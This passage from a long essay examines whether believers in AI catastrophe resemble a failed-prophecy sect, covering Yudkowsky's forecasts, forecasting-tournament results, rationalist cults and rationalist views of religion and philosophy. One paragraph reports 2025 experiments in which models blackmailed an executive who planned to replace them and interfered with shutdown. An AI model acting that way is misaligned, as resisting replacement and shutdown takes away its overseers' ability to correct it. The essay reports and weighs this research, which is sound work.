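The observers had also helped to cause the events they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he returned. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

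The group dissolved soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. Her later followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in them. Researchers who studied other disappointed groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, did not find the surge of recruiting either. Kelly suspects that scholars overestimate how often sects survive a failed prophecy, because sects that collapse leave nobody to study.

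Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that this focus on recruiting was too narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, even though they dropped the flood prediction. Kelly had anticipated this objection, arguing that the psychologists set a stricter standard, under which only belief in the specific prophecy counts. In AI, too, a forecaster might abandon a date but keep the outlook that produced it, and a critic would have to show which of the two a failed prediction should discredit.

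Believers don't always hold on to a belief after its predictions fail, so a critic who claims that believers in an AI catastrophe would do so needs evidence about this community in particular. Festinger and his colleagues may fit their theory better than Martin did, since they went on to promote their own prediction, with great success, after it failed.

### What would change their minds

Dorothy Martin did well on one of the tests because she named a day, and when it passed, her followers could see that she had been wrong. AI forecasters seldom make predictions that can be checked this way. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Nobody would be left to check the forecast if extinction happened, and survival until 2036 would be only weak evidence against it, since his estimate leaves up to a 90% chance of survival.

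The useful conditions are therefore ones that people could observe beforehand. Matthew Gray's list of five propositions, any one of which a doubter could attack, was a good start. People can also write down forecasts about the next few years and let someone else score them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, some of them experts in a particular danger and others superforecasters, made such forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and the climate. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

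If Bostrom says yes, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, because they gave that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he says no, the evidence would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no difference. An event's failure to happen can't discredit people who gave it a low probability, and this is as true of cautious doomsayers as of anyone else.

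By 2022, Yudkowsky was publicly putting the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at close to 100%, but he gave no date, which makes the prediction hard to test. It is reasonable to ask him what observation, short of a finished and friendly superintelligence, would lower his estimate to 50%. If nothing would, then little of his confidence beyond 50% is based on evidence.

### Predictions that have come due

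The most careful criticism of Yudkowsky's track record came from inside effective altruism. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel worried about newcomers who were frightened of AI mainly because Yudkowsky was.

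In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, most likely around 2008 or 2010. His institute backed a new programming language, Flare, to help with this. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing a program that could rewrite itself without needing much computing power. The systems that have since transformed the field needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's position would have suggested. Hanson also made a mistake in praising Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which led nowhere.

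Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was young in 1999, which partly excuses him. But his nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his current one, since both predict near-certain disaster from a new technology within a short time. He had also thought a great deal about the subject by then.

One commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but still downvoted the post. The commenter argued that people who open up a new field will get a lot wrong, and that quieter researchers have clean records because they never predicted anything bold. Garfinkel answered that having important ideas early and attaching accurate probabilities to them are different skills. That seems right. Yudkowsky has a strong claim to have noticed the problem before nearly everyone else, but he has little basis for saying it is 99% likely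 to kill us.

Another commenter showed why the exact probability matters. If AI is 99.99% certain to destroy humanity, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000. If the probability is 50%, it helps in half of possible futures. A funder who adopts Yudkowsky's confidence along with his ideas could stop funding a lot of useful work.

Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about whether to build superintelligence. In 2000, according to Religion News Service, he was writing that the singularity was a good thing and that "we should help make it happen". His institute began as an attempt to build superintelligence quickly, before someone destroyed the world with nanotechnology. He now wants a worldwide halt, and he has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. This reversal should count in his favour, because a closed believer would have found it much easier to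 keep going. It counts for less than it might, because he remained just as confident. Garfinkel found that when Yudkowsky discusses his early errors, he mostly explains why he was slow to see the danger of AI, and doesn't ask why he had been so sure of forecasts that failed.

The wider field has revised its arguments too. The early case for alarm rested partly on the assumption that AI would leap to superintelligence very suddenly, and by 2022 many researchers had moved away from that assumption. Most of them stayed alarmed, which could mean either that they had other arguments for concern or that their concern never depended on arguments. Some stayed concerned but lowered their estimate of the risk, which is some reason to believe the first explanation. Garfinkel, for example, put the risk at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and called even that extremely high.

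### Better results for the alarmed

The tournament provides a record that nobody cherry-picked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, and everyone underestimated the results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
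|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In each row, the experts assigned the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. The correct odds are probably not much higher than the ratio from a single row.

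The experts were also more worried, and their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the results don't show that the more worried participants understood AI better. Both groups also expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon from the air. The results are a good reason to distrust anyone who was sure that AI would progress slowly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a powerful AI would turn against people.

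Research on how models behave bears more directly on that. Long before language models existed, Yudkowsky and others argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue the goal once it was off. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email, and some tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. In other experiments that year, some models interfered with the mechanism for shutting them down.

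The early warnings gave reason to expect results like these, and people who had called the idea science fiction should now consider it more likely. However, the researchers built the scenarios to leave the models few other options. A model might also threaten people because it learned to from stories about machines that do so, some of them written on LessWrong. Such a model would still be dangerous, but its behavior would be weaker evidence for the argument about goals.

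### People who disagree

As early as 2007, Yudkowsky argued in his essay *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, slides towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. He thought calling the goal "rationality" gave no protection.

The slide happened anyway in some places. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people who had been close to groups that went wrong, and knows of perhaps half a dozen such groups. In Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, when someone complained, the leader, Brent Dill, asked several followers to speak to that person. If three of them thought Dill was in the wrong and the fourth didn't, he sent the fourth. No one person was to blame at Leverage Research, an organisation that hoped to produce a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived, worked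 and dated together, examined each other's minds in sessions lasting many hours, and kept their results secret from the organisation's other teams. Some came to believe in demons, and because of the secrecy, the saner teams couldn't tell the others that something had gone wrong.

Brennan, a rationalist who has dated or worked for some of the interviewees, does not accuse Yudkowsky of running a cult. Brennan says Yudkowsky keeps his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But Brennan does blame Yudkowsky's best-known essays for promising an art of thinking that would make readers brilliant, successful and important to humanity's future. Lonely or troubled people came looking for that, found ordinary people, and sometimes kept looking until someone claimed to offer what the essays had promised. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people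 in two of the groups, said of rationalists: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

Dissenters on the public forums have fared much better. People argued with Garfinkel at length, and he later published a list of what he thought his post had got right and wrong. When a blogger announced that they were no longer an "AI doomer", hundreds of people responded. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the blogger calls the criticisms mostly very good and says they changed their mind about one part of the argument. People who leave a closed sect don't usually describe their old friends' replies this way, though one blogger's experience proves little about everyone else's.

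So a member's freedom to disagree seems to depend on the setting. Members have considerable freedom on a public forum, but may have little in a shared house where the same people provide their rent, job and therapy. The wider community can unintentionally make this worse. Brennan reports that people from Leverage went to fewer parties because they had to keep defending their employer there, and so lost contact with other rationalists.

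### The killings and the attack on Altman's home

The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists named after a blogger known as Ziz. Brennan says they are linked to six violent deaths. Members stabbed their landlord with a sword. Maximilian Snyder, who seems to have known Ziz mainly through her blog, allegedly murdered Curtis Lind, the main witness in the case against several of them. The Ruffian recounts a gunfight in Vermont that killed a Border Patrol agent and one of the Zizians, and the shooting of another member's parents in Pennsylvania. It adds that most rationalists are appalled.

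In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. According to Religion News Service, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" in an interview and named Yudkowsky as an influence. Safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly denounced the attack. Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen responded the same day by saying that people who preach for an apocalypse cult share responsibility for their followers' violence.

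Andreessen is partly right about responsibility. Anyone who tells a large audience that a few named companies are about to kill everyone should expect some listeners to be unstable, and should condemn violence early and repeatedly. But a claim can be true even if stating it has bad consequences, just as an accurate warning about an epidemic can start a panic.

We can learn more about the community from the Zizians' conduct, because Brennan traces it to an idea. They held an obscure version of decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from a belief, and who are willing to break rules to reach a goal. Someone with both habits and a bad theory can do terrible things. Brennan thinks the stakes of AI made this worse, because members could feel that the fate of humanity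 depended on minor details of their lives. None of this affects how likely a superintelligence is to escape control, because the argument for that risk doesn't rely on the Zizians' decision theory.

One of Brennan's lessons does apply to the forecasts. Brennan advises more scepticism the longer and more abstract a chain of reasoning is, especially if it concludes that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. The case for AI doom is a fairly long chain with that kind of conclusion. If it had five necessary steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the conclusion would be 59% likely, well short of Yudkowsky's figure, though separate routes to disaster would raise the probability. Brennan also observes that rationalists have done best when predicting events in the outside world, such as the seriousness of COVID-19, and worst when theorising about human nature. An AI catastrophe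 would be an outside event, but forecasters get little of the prompt feedback they had in early 2020.

Nobody has measured whether rationalists produce more abusive groups than churches, start-ups or other subcultures of the same size. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interesting to read about.

### Friends who vouch for each other

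A week after Coxon's resignation, the software engineer Ian Duncan wrote *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), the best-known recent essay on the community's social ties. He argues that the public has to know who is giving the warning before it can weigh it. By his account, the subculture's arguments, marriages and feuds run through the organisations that now ask for the public's trust. He describes the Secular Solstice of December 2025, where nearly 500 people, including employees of organisations trying to build or contain AI, gathered in a Berkeley music hall. At the darkest moment, Raymond Arnold told them, his voice breaking, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it."

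Other reporting supports part of this picture. The deaths that Duncan attributes to people in a splinter group match Brennan's account. Religion News Service reports that Anthropic's founders, many with ties to effective altruism, raised early money from backers associated with the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. It is harder to establish how far these ties shape anyone's judgement, and a list of couples can't settle it. Duncan also has a position of his own, arguing in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) that the AI dangers worth worrying about are cheap hacking of fragile infrastructure and a few companies using fear to shut everyone else out of the technology.

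That essay has a section headed "A reference check is not an ad hominem", and the comparison is apt. An employer calls a candidate's former manager because the employer hasn't seen the candidate work, but the call would be pointless if the manager were the candidate's spouse.

Agreement is weaker evidence when people tend to make the same mistakes, and statisticians have a formula for how much weaker. Suppose *n* people are equally reliable, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they make the same ones. Their average estimate is then as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 100 people, that is about two independent people if the correlation is 0.5, and only about nine even if it is 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI-safety researchers, but it is unlikely to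 be low among people who read the same essays in their twenties, live in one city and grieve together each December.

Listeners should therefore give more weight to people outside the circle. The tournament's superforecasters are a reasonable choice, and so are the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey, whose work in the industry gives them different friends and interests. Their medians, 0.38% and 5% respectively, support neither Yudkowsky's near-certainty nor the claim that the danger is imaginary.

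Anthropic employees who own shares have more mixed financial incentives than the critics suggest. They gain if the company does well, and a reputation for taking danger seriously may help it do so. But warnings severe enough to cause a halt would make their shares worthless. Coxon gave up his equity, which removes one reason to doubt him but doesn't remove the influence of his friends.

### Putting the same tests to the optimists

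Confident optimists ought to face the same questions. Andreessen, Lonsdale and the president have all dismissed the danger, and they should say what evidence would make them take it seriously if experiments in which models blackmail their supervisors aren't enough. An optimist who answers that AI has never killed everyone is asking for evidence that would come too late for anyone to act on.

Their side has also made failed predictions. Yudkowsky forecast superhuman AI by about 2010 when he was an enthusiast trying to build it, so his error should embarrass people who promise a glorious future on a schedule at least as much as people who fear a terrible one. Those who reassured the public that AI would stay weak for decades made the opposite mistake, as the tournament shows. A fair comparison would need someone to collect Andreessen's forecasts as Garfinkel collected Yudkowsky's, preferably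 someone who invests in the same companies and publishes where other investors will read it.

Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that AI may not be so dangerous, to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are confrontational and poor at finding the truth, but he listed his arguments in an open letter so that others could criticise them. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about debates, but said that he had never meant to seek the truth with one and that he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable. Readers can compare the arguments in the two letters, but a wavering optimist might not find the opening of Alexander's letter inviting.

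The investors are less independent than the people they accuse. Andreessen's firm makes money when AI companies grow, and light regulation helps them grow, so anyone who discounts Hubinger's views because of his friends should discount Andreessen's too. Elon Musk, who according to Duncan called Coxon's resignation a psychological operation, is building a frontier laboratory himself.

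## Finding out what rationalists rejected, and why

Judging whether rationalists dismissed religion and philosophy too quickly requires knowing what they dismissed. It could be factual claims, the authority of a text or school, practices such as prayer, or institutions such as churches and journals. People can reject one part of a tradition and keep another, as when someone doubts that the Red Sea parted but still keeps the Sabbath, or rejects a philosopher's methods but shares most of that philosopher's conclusions.

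### Yudkowsky on God and scripture

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and takes most of his examples of religion from the Hebrew Bible. In *Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable* (2007), he attacked the idea that no evidence can count against religion because it concerns only ethics and meaning. He argued that scripture contains claims about law, history and biology, stated as confidently as its moral claims. In one of his examples, Elijah challenges the priests of Baal to see whose god will set fire to a sacrifice, which Yudkowsky describes as an early experiment with a control group.

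He thought many of these claims had since failed. Early Egyptologists expected to find traces of Hebrew tribes in Egypt but found none, and they learned that Egypt ruled much of Canaan at the supposed time of the Exodus. In his account, better institutions took over law, history and science from religion, which left it with ethics. He thought religion should have lost its authority over ethics too, because people now condemn the slavery that the Bible permits, and a God who could have teleported the slaves out of Egypt had no need to kill the country's firstborn children.

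His case against scripture's history is stronger than his case against its moral authority. A commenter asked why religious people can't disavow ancient practices, as lawyers have disavowed trial by combat. Another replied that no lawyer still cites the duelling code, whereas Christians still cite Moses and Paul. This is a good reply only to people who treat scripture as the final authority on how to live, rather than as the start of a long debate about it.

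Some defenders of evolution say that science excludes creationism by definition, because creationism invokes the supernatural. Yudkowsky thought this avoided a confrontation. In *Excluding the Supernatural* (2008), he used the writer Richard Carrier's definition of a supernatural explanation as one that appeals to mental things with no non-mental parts. If a tree spirit turned out under a microscope to consist of quarks and electrons, people would soon stop thinking of her as supernatural.

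He therefore recommended translating each religious claim into a natural one that makes the same predictions. An archaeologist looking for Pharaoh's drowned army doesn't need to know whether God or an alien with advanced technology parted the sea. Either way, there should be bones and armour. Yudkowsky said there were none and concluded that the claim had failed a fair test.

He also argued, more ambitiously, that the idea of an irreducible mind is confused. If human brains consist of simple parts, then simple parts can produce any prediction a human can make. So no observation could favour an irreducible God over a reducible being that behaves in the same way, or the reverse. The choice between them then rests on a preference for theories without complicated basic ingredients, a philosophical position that many theists dispute. The translation method also can't test the claim of a believer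 who says only that God keeps the laws of physics in existence, since that claim predicts nothing an archaeologist could look for.

Yudkowsky ends the essay with the sort of remark the critics have in mind, writing that any supposed designer of human-level AI who speaks respectfully of religious beliefs is either "clearly not an expert on reducing mental things to nonmental things" or lying. He is judging people's competence by how respectfully they speak of religion. Rosalind Picard, who founded the study of how computers can recognise emotions, is a Christian, and much of her work consists of finding physical signs of mental states.

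*Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) has the closest connection to Yudkowsky's later fears about AI. As a child, he expected God to allow small misfortunes but to step in before anything terrible happened. He asks readers to imagine a world that runs on a few fixed rules, like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The rules and the starting position mathematically determine what happens next, and even God could not change the answer. Yudkowsky thinks we live in a world like that, and that if its rules produce a conqueror who tortures innocent people and dies happy, nothing in them will stop him.

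Yudkowsky says many atheists still reason as though some things were "not allowed". He had once believed this of human extinction, and he suspected other rationalists of trusting democracy or technology in the same way. On this account, he came to fear extinction by giving up the last of his belief in a protector, which is nearly the reverse of what Lonsdale describes. But the argument shows only that extinction is possible, so a person could accept all of it and still think extinction very unlikely. The essay also ends with Yudkowsky's hope that people might one day build a fairer world in which a superintelligence finds the raw universe much less dangerous, and Lonsdale could point out that this is quite close to the job Yudkowsky once gave to God.

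Rationalists have been far more willing to borrow religious practices. Besides the Secular Solstice, they keep Petrov Day, which honours the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. LessWrong also has a series of essays on the value of the Sabbath. Yudkowsky himself came to regret how he had written about ideas he considered stupid. He listed this among his mistakes in a 2015 preface to his collected essays, and said he now took more seriously the risk of building communities that openly mock outsiders' views.

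### Muehlhauser on philosophers

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Yudkowsky's institute, argued both for and against academic philosophy within eight days in March 2011. He had spent thousands of hours reading philosophy, and contemporary atheist philosophers had persuaded him to give up fundamentalist Christianity.

In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, Muehlhauser told his fellow rationalists that they were largely writing philosophy already. Their standard positions had been common since the 1960s among followers of W. V. Quine, who thought philosophy should be continuous with science. Quine rejected the idea that people can learn about the world by reasoning alone. He also preferred to show that many traditional questions were confused, rather than try to answer them. Yudkowsky had written that he had never heard of any central repository of philosophy done in this spirit.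 Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers did it, and he had listed more than 20 useful contributions from the field.

Yudkowsky answered that he had invented the relevant positions himself as his work on AI required them, and had then searched online for the most similar positions in philosophy. He thought the philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purposes, and that some ideas take less time to reinvent than to look up and modify. Muehlhauser accepted this account of where the ideas came from. Another commenter asked which philosophers Yudkowsky had read on the subject and what was wrong with their versions. Readers would need to know both to judge whether reinventing the ideas had been worthwhile.

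So the debts to philosophy that Muehlhauser described are mostly that philosophers had reached many of the rationalists' conclusions first. Yudkowsky denied having learned these conclusions from them. He may have absorbed some without noticing, since ideas that Quine's generation argued over were common among scientifically minded people by the time he was reading.

Eight days later Muehlhauser published *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, which mainly criticised the use of intuitions as evidence. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means telling the truth and returning what you owe. Socrates objects that it would be unjust to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad, and everyone drops the definition. Philosophers still argue this way, and Muehlhauser thought they knew almost nothing about how brains produce such judgements. He also complained that they keep reinterpreting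 dead authors, that few of them study cognitive science or AI, and that journals favour familiar positions. He made exceptions for Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dennett, and noted that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had based his celebrated work on causation partly on earlier work by philosophers.

Muehlhauser rejected a method and an institution much more than a set of conclusions. Even his complaint about intuitions came partly from philosophers. His earlier post quoted at length from the preface to *Rethinking Intuition*, which reports a growing agreement among philosophers that their reliance on intuition was a serious problem.

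In *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn’t*, Muehlhauser later compared scores on a three-question test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. People with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3, a crowd at a Fourth of July fireworks display 1.53, and people at a LessWrong meetup 2.69. The result is evidence against the idea that studying philosophy makes people careful. But rationalists often discuss puzzles of this kind, so many people at the meetup may have seen the questions before, and someone can be quick to spot a trick question without being good at judging arguments about the mind. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, Muehlhauser put the share of worthless work at perhaps 99% in philosophy and 88% in physics, but those figures were rhetorical.

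A professional philosopher who posted as "djc", and whom other users identified as David Chalmers, thought it "perfectly healthy" for rationalists to mostly ignore his profession. He wrote that people who work in isolation make mistakes and reinvent things, but also have new ideas. He wanted those ideas to reach philosophers, and had sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory, over a hundred pages long, to five of the world's leading experts. Those who replied had not understood the main point, which he thought was the paper's fault.

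### A rationalist theory goes to a journal

Philosophers later properly tested a descendant of that paper, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a new account of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, the most popular existing account, you pick the act with the best expected consequences. Under functional decision theory, you instead ask what would happen if your method of deciding gave one answer or another, both in your own choice and in anyone else's prediction of it.

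The difference shows up in a variant of Newcomb's problem. You face two transparent boxes. The left one holds $1,000. The right one holds $1 million if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. People who always take only the right box average $990,000, and people who always take both average $11,000. Yet you can see what is in the boxes, and whatever you see, taking both gives you $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, while Yudkowsky and Soares take only the right one.

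Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his report in 2018. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's other writing and called many of his LessWrong posts "gems". But he wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory gave "insane" advice. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and will never be in such a position again. Under the theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less attractive targets. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed, so it is too late to become a less attractive target. He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from premises the other accepted.

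Schwarz's reasons against publication were separate from this disagreement. To apply the theory, you have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it doesn't give. By the ordinary rules of mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so you could conclude that the right-hand box would be empty or that it would be full. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as an open problem. They also repeatedly said that their agents do better than others without giving a neutral measure of success, and they didn't mention David Gauthier or Justin Fisher, two philosophers who had proposed very similar theories. Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He said that the reason was not that Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

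Rationalists replied to Schwarz in a LessWrong thread, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. Several argued that his blackmail case could not arise, since a perfect predictor would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. One widely admired comment added that when you seem to face a blackmailer, you may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, in which case your refusal protects the real you. The commenter thought mainstream philosophers were almost incapable of noticing the assumption that kept them from seeing this.

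Other users defended Schwarz. They pointed out that the paper recommends refusing even when the predictor is imperfect, so a person who refuses can still be blackmailed. One added that if you might be a simulation in the blackmailer's mind, causal decision theory can also tell you to refuse. The same user said philosophers could hardly be blamed for missing an argument the paper never made. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish people who follow the new theory often do better on average, but he didn't think average success was the right test of a single choice.

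*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) eventually defended the theory in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, and Levinstein is an academic philosopher. Before that article appeared, William MacAskill had observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many rationalists took the theory very seriously and academic decision theorists did not. A later essay, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that philosophers are asking which act is rational now, while rationalists are asking which policy you would have wanted to bind yourself to beforehand. The essay also names a closer academic relative than either of those Schwarz mentioned, Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, which seems to give the same advice.

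Both sides deserve some credit in this case. The referee took an outsider's idea seriously and thought it made a significant point, and a rationalist found a philosopher to help improve it. But Schwarz complained about missing literature and unclear writing, problems Muehlhauser had tried to prevent in 2011 by telling rationalists to use standard terms and keep papers under 20 pages. Muehlhauser had also warned that anyone who finds little relevant work has almost certainly not looked hard enough.

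### How many believe

Rationalists are much less religious than the people around them. In 2014 Scott Alexander, who ran LessWrong's surveys at the time, mentioned that about 7% of rationalists were theists. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 3,083 people answered the LessWrong survey in 2016, but only 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022, so we can learn little from the recent surveys about the community as a whole. Surveys of effective altruists have also found a large non-religious majority, with little change between 2019 and 2022. Their organisers rotate questions about religion, politics and diet, so they don't ask about religion every year.

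The Pew Research Center found that 4% of American adults called themselves atheists in 2023. *Survey Landscaping and Email Housekeeping* cites another Pew study, in which 16% said in 2023–24 that they did not believe in God, up from 5% in 2007. The questions differ because an agnostic doesn't believe in God but may not deny that God exists. Rationalists are also younger than Americans in general. In *the general social survey and the acx survey*, the average age is 37.6 among readers of Alexander's current blog and 50 in the national sample. Neither the wording nor the age difference comes close to explaining the gap.

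These figures don't measure how carefully rationalists reached their conclusions. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser each left a religion they had known as members, and no survey here measures how many others did the same. But a former believer can still be ignorant of most religious traditions, since leaving Orthodox Judaism, for example, doesn't teach anyone much about Buddhism.

### A member asks why

One longtime LessWrong user, posting under a pseudonym to avoid drama, asked the forum to explain its aversion to religion. The user proposed two explanations. The first was that religions make false claims, such as the physical resurrection of Jesus, which the user agreed was false. The second was that religion lies near a "fault line" in the human mind, so that people who go too close start believing many other false things. The user distrusted this second explanation because it resembled creationists'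 warnings not to listen to biologists. The user also thought religions might offer better guidance on some parts of life than most materialists have.

The best answers were about habits of thought. A lifelong atheist argued that believing one false thing does limited damage, whereas a religion that praises faith and treats doubt as a sin weakens a person's ability to notice any mistake. Someone else replied that the religious people they knew very rarely thought this way. Another user argued that any belief you refuse to give up, religious or not, will distort related beliefs. For example, a person determined to believe that ivermectin cures COVID will misjudge which medical studies are good. On this view, religious beliefs distort more because they concern large and central questions.

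A former Protestant on the forum had objected to a church that tried to control what people thought, and only later learned that in many religions, what people do matters more than what they think. Since most of the forum's users come from English-speaking, largely Protestant cultures, many may have rejected that kind of religion and generalised to the rest. Another user recalled that LessWrong drew many early members from the internet atheism of the 2000s, which was partly a reaction to the political power of American evangelicals. If these two users are right, some of the aversion comes from bad experiences with one branch of Christianity, and arguments about the resurrection won't remove it.

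One user connected the question to extinction, because most religions teach that the world has a purpose, and a believer may find it hard to imagine an accident ending it. Somebody fairly objected that this was a double standard, since extinction would also be less likely if we lived in a computer simulation, and nobody on LessWrong holds that against the simulation hypothesis. A few users denied that there was any aversion to explain and cited the Solstice and the Sabbath essays. Others said that religion, like politics, is a subject people argue about badly.

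The thread drew only a few dozen comments from people who chose to reply, so it can't show how common each reason is. Members disagree about whether the forum is still hostile to religion. In another discussion, one member complained that LessWrong had abandoned its early atheism and that anyone who now wrote as Yudkowsky once did would be heavily downvoted. Another thought members were as atheist as ever but had lost interest in the subject.

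### San Francisco and the Pope

Jeremy Nixon compared AI to the Second Coming in the May 2026 *New York Times* article about San Francisco's dismissal of Pope Leo XIV's warnings. In the extracts on New Savanna, he also finds more spirituality in a Vatican speech by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah than in the Pope's own words. Olah had described finding states inside AI models that work like joy, fear and grief. Nixon acknowledged that these claims were not necessarily scientific.

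Nothing in the extracts suggests that Nixon speaks for rationalists or AI-safety researchers. Many founders and leading researchers of Anthropic and OpenAI came to the first gatherings at his hacker house, but his start-up aims to automate the creation of AI, the step that many safety advocates fear most. Rayan Krishnan, whom the article also quotes, was only describing other people's views. Olah has the best claim of the three to represent safety research, because he has spent years studying what happens inside AI models, partly to make them safer. He had accepted an invitation to speak at the Vatican.

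Nixon shares some reading with the rationalists, since he grew up reading Richard Dawkins. But Yudkowsky's 2008 essays give him little support. By Yudkowsky's definition, a machine made of ordinary parts would not be a god, and Yudkowsky had specifically warned atheists against trusting that technology must turn out well.

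## Judging whether a tradition was set aside too soon

Yudkowsky rejected scripture mainly because he thought its factual claims had proved false, and Muehlhauser rejected academic philosophy mainly for its methods. Both could be right and still have stopped looking too early, since people who get history wrong or argue carelessly may still know something useful. Whether they did depends on how likely a longer search was to find something useful, and whether it would have been worth the time.

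### Bitter manioc

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known reason for patience with traditions. His example is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that people in the Americas have grown for thousands of years. The bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, but they release cyanide.

Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon remove the poison over several days. They scrape the roots, grate them, and wash the pulp to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid. They boil the liquid and drink it, but leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them. Chronic cyanide poisoning is rare among people who do all this.

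Suppose a woman wants to save time preparing manioc. She finds that boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, so she drops the other steps. Her family seems fine for years, but some of the cyanide remains and does its damage slowly. When somebody's legs grow weak or a goitre appears, nothing links the illness to a shortcut she took long ago. She has poisoned her family even though she reasoned well from everything she could see. Something similar happened on a large scale after the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods for processing it. The crop spread quickly, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

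Nobody had to understand cyanide for the method to develop. In Henrich's account, people copy the whole routine of neighbours who are doing well, so thorough routines spread over many generations. A woman who follows one may be unable to give any reason for it except that it is her people's custom.

So a practice can be sound even if nobody who follows it can explain why. But the manioc routine had been tested, in a way, because people who got it wrong fell ill, and so did their children. Bloodletting lasted about two thousand years because most patients recovered anyway and their physicians took the credit. A belief about the afterlife gets even less correction than bloodletting did. A long-lived rule about food or quarrels between neighbours therefore deserves a second look more than a long-lived doctrine about God does.

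### Four billion believers

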